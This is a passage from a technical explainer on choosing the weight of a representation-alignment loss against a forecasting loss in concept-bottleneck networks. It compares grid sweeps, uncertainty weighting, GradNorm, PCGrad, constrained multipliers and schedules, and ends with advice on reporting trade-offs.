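A free component matters most when the named concepts leave a lot out. Removing the free component (the remainder) from the language model noticeably reduced the model's capability. Adding one to the forecasting network made little difference, perhaps because the forecasts need little from the bottleneck. However, the named concepts explain less when a free component contributes more.

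The evidence on spare capacity is weaker. The gap narrows as Guide Labs' small models get larger, which fits the idea that larger networks can accommodate concepts more easily, but the fixed size of the concept library would produce the same pattern. M-CBM loses accuracy at the bottleneck between the features and the answer. Capacity in the earlier layers can't explain that loss, because those layers were unchanged.

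By these standards, the electricity result is a lenient one, because nothing limits leakage into its concept components. A strict version would be easy to build, because the hour and the linear forecast can both be calculated from the input. The later layers could receive those exact values instead of the two concept components, along with the free component, so the concepts could carry no extra information. If the error stayed within a few per cent of an ordinary network's, leakage could not explain why the loss in forecasting accuracy is so small.

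## Ways of setting the weight

Van Sprang's team used α = 0.3 on all six forecasting datasets, while Koh's team tuned the weight separately for the X-ray and bird datasets. A single value is simpler, but it can balance the two losses very differently from one dataset to the next.

### The same α on different data

With a feed-forward bottleneck and a free component, the test error was 0.207 on electricity and 3.661 on illness. Setting α = 0.3 multiplies the task loss by 0.7, so the forecasting term is about 0.14 on electricity and 2.6 on illness. The alignment term can't exceed 0.3 on either dataset, because 1 − CKA is never above 1. It can therefore be up to about twice as large as the forecasting term on electricity, but less than an eighth as large on illness. Illness would need an α of about 0.88 to have the same maximum ratio as electricity.

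This estimate uses the published test errors, and the imbalance was probably smaller during training. With the usual rescaling, always predicting the mean gives a training error of about 1, so a trained network's training error on illness should be below 1 even if its test error is 3.7.

The sizes of the gradients also matter more than the sizes of the losses. Adding 3 to the task loss would change its value but not affect training. Unpredictable variation in the data similarly raises the loss by an amount that no change in the parameters can remove. CKA ignores the overall scale of a representation, so if a component's activations are ten times larger, the alignment gradient with respect to them is ten times smaller, while the task gradient may not shrink.

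Even the choice of units changes the effect of a given α. Recording consumption in a unit ten times smaller, without rescaling, would multiply every squared error by 100, so an α of 0.3 would have the effect that 0.004 had before.

### Sweeping a grid

The most direct method is to try many weights and plot the results:

1. Choose weights that are evenly spaced in ratio, and add 0. The values 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99 for α correspond to a λ of about 0.11, 0.33, 1, 3, 9, 32 and 99, so each is roughly three times the last.
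2. Train several networks from different seeds at each weight.
3. Measure both losses on validation data and plot one against the other.
4. Discard every network that another network beats on both losses. The remaining ones approximate the Pareto front.
5. Pick a network from the front and measure it on test data.

On electricity, eight weights with five seeds each would take about 20 hours on one graphics card.

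Evenly spaced weights don't guarantee evenly spaced results. If two neighbouring weights give very different networks, the next run should use a weight between them. *SURF* (2026) automates this kind of adjustment to spread the solutions evenly along the front. If a gap remains between the results however close together the weights are, the front may bulge outwards there.

The learning rate can distort a sweep over α. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, simulated the common practice of trying three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting all three up or down together produced a standard deviation in the best result six to seven times as large as changing the random seed did. The best learning rate may differ between α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, so in a sweep with a single learning rate, the effect of a poor learning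 rate can look like an effect of the alignment loss.

### Scaling by the losses at the start

A cheaper method measures both losses before training and uses their ratio:

$$\lambda=\tilde\lambda\times\frac{|T_0|}{|A_0|}$$

T₀ and A₀ are the task and auxiliary losses of the untrained network on one batch, and λ̃ is the relative weight the researcher chooses. The resulting λ stays fixed throughout training.

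Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* for networks that learn from simulations which parameter values could have produced a set of data. The first part of such a network condenses the data into summary numbers, and the second turns these into a probability distribution over the parameters. The auxiliary loss trains some of the summary numbers to estimate the parameters directly. The team recommend leaving others free, like the free component in the electricity network. They found the auxiliary loss similarly effective for any λ̃ from 1 to 16.

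The weight did matter in their experiment on eye movements. A fixed λ of 100 gave better estimates of individual parameters in some settings but a worse distribution overall. With one combination of architectures, a λ̃ of 1 did not improve the estimate of one of the two hardest parameters. They conclude that the best weight depends on the architecture and may need careful tuning.

Their explanation of why the auxiliary loss helps also suggests why so many weights worked. In ordinary training, the second part of the network learns to ignore a summary number that carries no information, so that number gets almost no gradient and stays uninformative. An auxiliary loss can make the number informative without a precisely chosen weight. Its target is also the quantity that the network has to infer, so the two losses mostly push the network in the same direction. The weight could matter more for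 a concept that is less closely related to the task.

If the electricity network starts with a forecast error of 1 and an alignment loss of 0.7, a λ̃ of 1 gives α ≈ 0.59 and a λ̃ of 16 gives α ≈ 0.96. Most of this range lies above 0.7, where the electricity sweep has no usable results. The formula would also give all six datasets similar weights if their rescaled series start with similar errors, so it can't correct an imbalance that develops later in training.

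### Adjusting the weight automatically

Other methods adjust the weights during training. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) divides them into loss-balancing and gradient-balancing methods, and notes that multi-task learning usually treats all objectives as equally important. That assumption doesn't suit an alignment loss. A grid operator might accept 1% more forecast error for a readable clock but refuse 10%, and neither the losses nor their gradients contain this preference.

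#### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall and colleagues introduced uncertainty weighting in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017). With T for the task loss and A for the alignment loss, the two-loss version in *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) becomes

$$\frac{T}{2\sigma_1^2}+\frac{A}{2\sigma_2^2}+\log(\sigma_1\sigma_2)$$

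Training adjusts σ₁ and σ₂ along with the network. A larger σ reduces the weight of its loss, and the logarithm keeps σ from growing indefinitely, as *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains.

Setting the derivatives with respect to σ₁ and σ₂ to zero gives σ₁² = T and σ₂² = A. The alignment loss therefore gets a relative weight of λ = T/A. In the electricity sweep at α = 0.5, the test error was 0.200 and the alignment loss about 0.09, which gives λ ≈ 2.2, or α ≈ 0.69. The same calculation with the figures from α = 0.7 gives α ≈ 0.65. On this dataset, uncertainty weighting would probably settle on an α where the error curve is flat.

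The method could behave badly in other settings because it in effect minimises the product of the two losses. Substituting the best σ values into the formula leaves a constant plus half the logarithm of T × A. With the losses (w−3)² and (w−2)², the product is zero at w = 3 and at w = 2, so training ends at one of these points instead of at a compromise between them. Real losses rarely reach zero, but the method still favours the loss that comes closest to it. If the hour were the only concept and its alignment loss fell to 0.01, a task loss of 0.2 would give λ = 20, or α ≈ 0.95.

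The formula's derivation also assumes that each error is normally distributed noise. That is reasonable for a forecast, but 1 − CKA isn't an error of this kind, so σ₂ doesn't represent an uncertainty.

Kendall's team trained a network to label street scenes, separate individual objects and estimate depth. The σ values settled after about 100 steps, giving final weights of about 23 : 0.22 : 1, while the network took more than 10,000 steps to train. For nearly all of training, the method was therefore close to a fixed weighting, which a search could in principle have found.

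#### GradNorm

GradNorm, from 2018, balances gradients. At each step it measures the length of every loss's weighted gradient on the shared parameters, and changes the weights to bring each length closer to

$$\bar G\times r_i^{\gamma}$$

Here Ḡ is the average length, and rᵢ is loss i's current value as a fraction of its starting value, divided by the average of this fraction over all losses. A loss that has improved less than the others gets a larger gradient, and the researcher chooses γ to control how much larger. With γ = 0, all the weighted gradients should have the same length.

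With two losses, this last condition does little to determine which trade-off the method reaches. At the minimum of any weighted sum, the two weighted gradients on the shared parameters cancel, so they have the same length. Every trade-off that a fixed weight can reach therefore meets the condition, and the one GradNorm reaches depends on the course of training.

### Dropping or projecting conflicting gradients

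Du and colleagues proposed a rule in 2018 that protects the main task. Let g_T be the task gradient and g_A the alignment gradient on the shared parameters. The update uses

$$g=\begin{cases}g_T+\lambda g_A & \text{if } g_T\cdot g_A\ge 0\\ g_T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A negative dot product means a small step to improve alignment would make the forecast worse, so the rule leaves the alignment gradient out of that update.

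PCGrad keeps both gradients but removes the part of each that opposes the other. When the dot product is negative, it replaces the task gradient with

$$g_T-\frac{g_T\cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\,g_A$$

and changes the alignment gradient in the same way, using the original g_T. Then it adds the two results.

For example, let g_T = (1, 0) and g_A = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1. PCGrad changes the task gradient to (0.5, 0.5) and the alignment gradient to (0, 1), which add up to (0.5, 1.5). A small step against this sum lowers both losses. The original gradients add up to (0, 1), and a small step against that sum lowers the alignment loss but leaves the task loss almost unchanged. Du's rule would use (1, 0), which lowers the task loss and raises the alignment loss.

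The rules can also produce different final networks. In the one-number example, the task loss is lowest at w = 3 and the alignment loss at w = 2, so their gradients conflict only between 2 and 3. If training starts at w = 0, Du's rule takes w all the way to 3 because it drops the alignment gradient once w passes 2, and the final network is no better aligned than one trained on the task alone. PCGrad stops just past 2 because, with a single number, projecting either conflicting gradient removes all of it. If training starts at w = 5 instead, PCGrad stops just below 3.

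Kurin and colleagues prove more generally that, with two losses, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if the sum of the losses could still fall. If a researcher uses PCGrad to avoid choosing a weight, the trade-off between the losses therefore depends partly on where training starts.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A researcher can also state how similar the representation has to be and let training find the weight. The problem is then to minimise the task loss T while keeping the alignment loss A at or below a limit c. A simple algorithm does this with an adjustable multiplier:

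1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Take a training step on T + λ(A − c).
3. Replace λ with λ + η(A − c), or with 0 if the result is negative. The step size η is small.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network and λ settle.

The multiplier rises while the representation is less similar than required and falls when it is more similar. In the one-number example with a limit of 0.25, the multiplier settles at λ = 1, where w = 2.5 and both losses are 0.25. Setting α to 0.5 gives the same result, so the only advantage of using a limit here is that it avoids a search for the weight.

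On a front that bulges outwards, such as the quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), a limit on the alignment loss can select a network that no fixed weight selects. Suppose the alignment loss may be at most 0.6. The best network within this limit has a task loss of 0.8, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The limit excludes the perfectly accurate end, whose alignment loss is 1, and the perfectly aligned end has a higher task loss of 1.

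The simple algorithm can still fail to find this network. For any given λ, the lowest total remains at one of the ends, so λ could rise until the network jumps to perfect alignment, then fall until it jumps back. A squared penalty for missing the limit prevents this:

$$T+\lambda(A-c)+\frac{\rho}{2}(A-c)^2$$

With c = 0.6 and λ = 0.75, the totals without the penalty (ρ = 0) are 0.80 for the desired network, 0.30 at the accurate end and 0.55 at the aligned end. Setting ρ = 10 leaves the desired network at 0.80 but raises the accurate end to 1.10 and the aligned end to 2.35, and the desired network then has the lowest total on the whole front.

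The reverse problem is to maximise similarity while limiting the forecast error, for example to no more than 2% above the same network's error at α = 0. This suits users who know how much accuracy they can give up.

Limits are easier to interpret than α, since a CKA of at least 0.9 with the hour is the same requirement whatever the size of the forecast error. The electricity loss averages the concepts, so scores of 0.99 and 0.61 count the same as two scores of 0.80. If each concept had its own limit and multiplier, a high score for the hour could not make up for a poor match to the linear forecast.

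The main danger is setting a limit that the network can't meet. In the electricity sweep, the similarity for the linear-forecast component never got much above 0.8. If the limit were 0.9, the multiplier for that component would keep growing, and the forecasts would probably get worse for no benefit. A run at α = 1 shows roughly how much similarity the network can reach.

### Weights that change during training

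Some evidence from image generators suggests that an alignment loss can help early in training and hinder it later. A diffusion model learns to produce images by removing noise. The REPA training method adds a loss that aligns the model's intermediate features with those of a pretrained vision network such as DINOv2. *V-Co* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this speeds up training and improves the images. It also cites results suggesting that the alignment helps most early on, and that applying it too rigidly may restrict the representation too much.

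Work from 2025 therefore switched the alignment loss off partway through training. As a formula, the weight is

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}\alpha_0 & \text{before step } t_{\text{stop}}\\ 0 & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

A plausible explanation is that an untrained generator needs general features, such as shapes and objects, which the pretrained network already has. Later, the generator has to produce fine detail that those features leave out, and the two losses begin to conflict. Researchers could track the angle between the two losses' gradients and switch off the alignment loss once the gradients oppose each other in most batches.

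This schedule is riskier when the purpose is interpretability. In an image generator, the aligned features are a means to better images, so it doesn't matter if they change after the loss is switched off. In the electricity network, people want to read the aligned component, and at α = 0 nothing keeps it aligned with the hour. Researchers could freeze the layers up to the bottleneck when they switch off the loss, but those layers could then no longer adapt to the forecasting task. They could also lower α to a small value instead of 0. With any schedule, the similarity that matters is the finished network's.

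### Elaborate methods against a tuned fixed weight

Most tests of automatic methods use several tasks that matter equally, such as translation into two languages. Xin and colleagues trained networks to translate from English into French and a second language, and varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%, which is equivalent to varying a fixed weight. GradNorm, PCGrad and three other methods all produced networks on the same trade-off curve as the fixed weights. In most runs, the automatically adjusted weights hardly changed.

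The automatic methods fared worse when the second language was Romanian, which had far fewer examples. They stayed close to equal weights and did clearly worse on test data than a fixed weighting of about 30 to 70, which gave the best test results in both languages.

Computing separate gradients for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin's team used the same training time for a network four times as deep, with fixed loss weights, and results improved for both languages. This suggests that extra capacity may reduce the conflict caused by an alignment loss more than a more sophisticated way of weighting that loss.

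Kurin's team found that equal weights matched the automatic methods even on street scenes, where one loss was roughly ten times smaller than the other. They suggest that the automatic methods work partly by preventing overfitting, which ordinary regularisation also does.

Equal weights aren't always good enough, however. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, compared several methods on two driving datasets. The table gives the average change in performance relative to separate networks for each task:

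| Method | NuScenes, 2 tasks | CityScapes, 3 tasks | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14% worse | 10.62% worse | 1 |
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | 0.44% better | 1.42% better | 1, but 20 runs |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.95% worse | 5.69% worse | About 1 |
| GradNorm | 1.07% worse | 12.11% worse | 2.5 to 2.9 |

The comparison favours the fixed weights, because the best of 20 runs will look good partly by chance, but chance can hardly explain a gap of 7 points or more on CityScapes. Kurin's team also used CityScapes, but with two tasks, a different network and more attention to regularisation, so the two results for equal weights don't directly contradict each other. In both papers, complicated methods had no consistent advantage over well-chosen fixed weights.

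Yang's team then looked at what good fixed weights have in common. Across 19 weightings, the better ones tended to produce gradients of similar size. Their method, AutoScale, uses the early part of training to find weights with this property and keeps them fixed for the rest. For a task loss and an alignment loss, the corresponding weight is

$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert g_T\rVert}{\lVert g_T\rVert+\lVert g_A\rVert}$$

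If the task gradient has length 0.5 and the alignment gradient has length 0.1, α is 0.83. This value is a sensible starting point for a sweep, but it may not suit someone who cares mainly about forecasts, because Yang's team judged weights by average performance over tasks that counted equally.

*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) trained new networks with loss weights fixed at the values an automatic method had produced. The results were competitive, which supports Xin's conclusion, but in one setting they varied much more between runs. Automatic adjustment may therefore make training more stable even when it doesn't lead to a better final weighting.

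A single alignment loss has only one relative weight, so the strongest argument for automatic methods, the compute a search requires, hardly applies. Trying five values for each of 39 relative weights is impossible, but a short sweep over one weight is practical for a network that trains in half an hour, and it shows the user the available trade-offs. For a large language model, where even a second training run may require too much compute, a sweep on smaller models or a method like AutoScale is more realistic.

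### Reporting a trade-off

A report of how much accuracy an alignment loss costs should include the following:

- *A control at α = 0 with the same architecture.* This isolates the effect of the loss.
- *Weights close to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.99.* These networks may need longer training.
- *Several seeds at every weight, with the learning rate tuned at each.* The spread between seeds alone can make a difference look more certain than it is.
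- *Both losses on held-out data, from the same network.* On CityScapes, Kurin's team allowed a different stopping point for each measure. This is fair for comparing optimisers, but it would hide a trade-off between accuracy and alignment. Similarity scores should also appear separately for each concept.
- *A weight chosen on validation data.* Suppose four weights are equally good, with an error of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.005 over five seeds. Picking the one with the lowest average test error would make its error look about 1% lower than it is, which is as large as some of the effects in question.
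- *The exact form of both losses.* Readers need to know whether the alignment loss is a sum or an average over concepts, how the data were rescaled, and which loss decides when training stops. If the total loss decides, changing α also changes the length of training.
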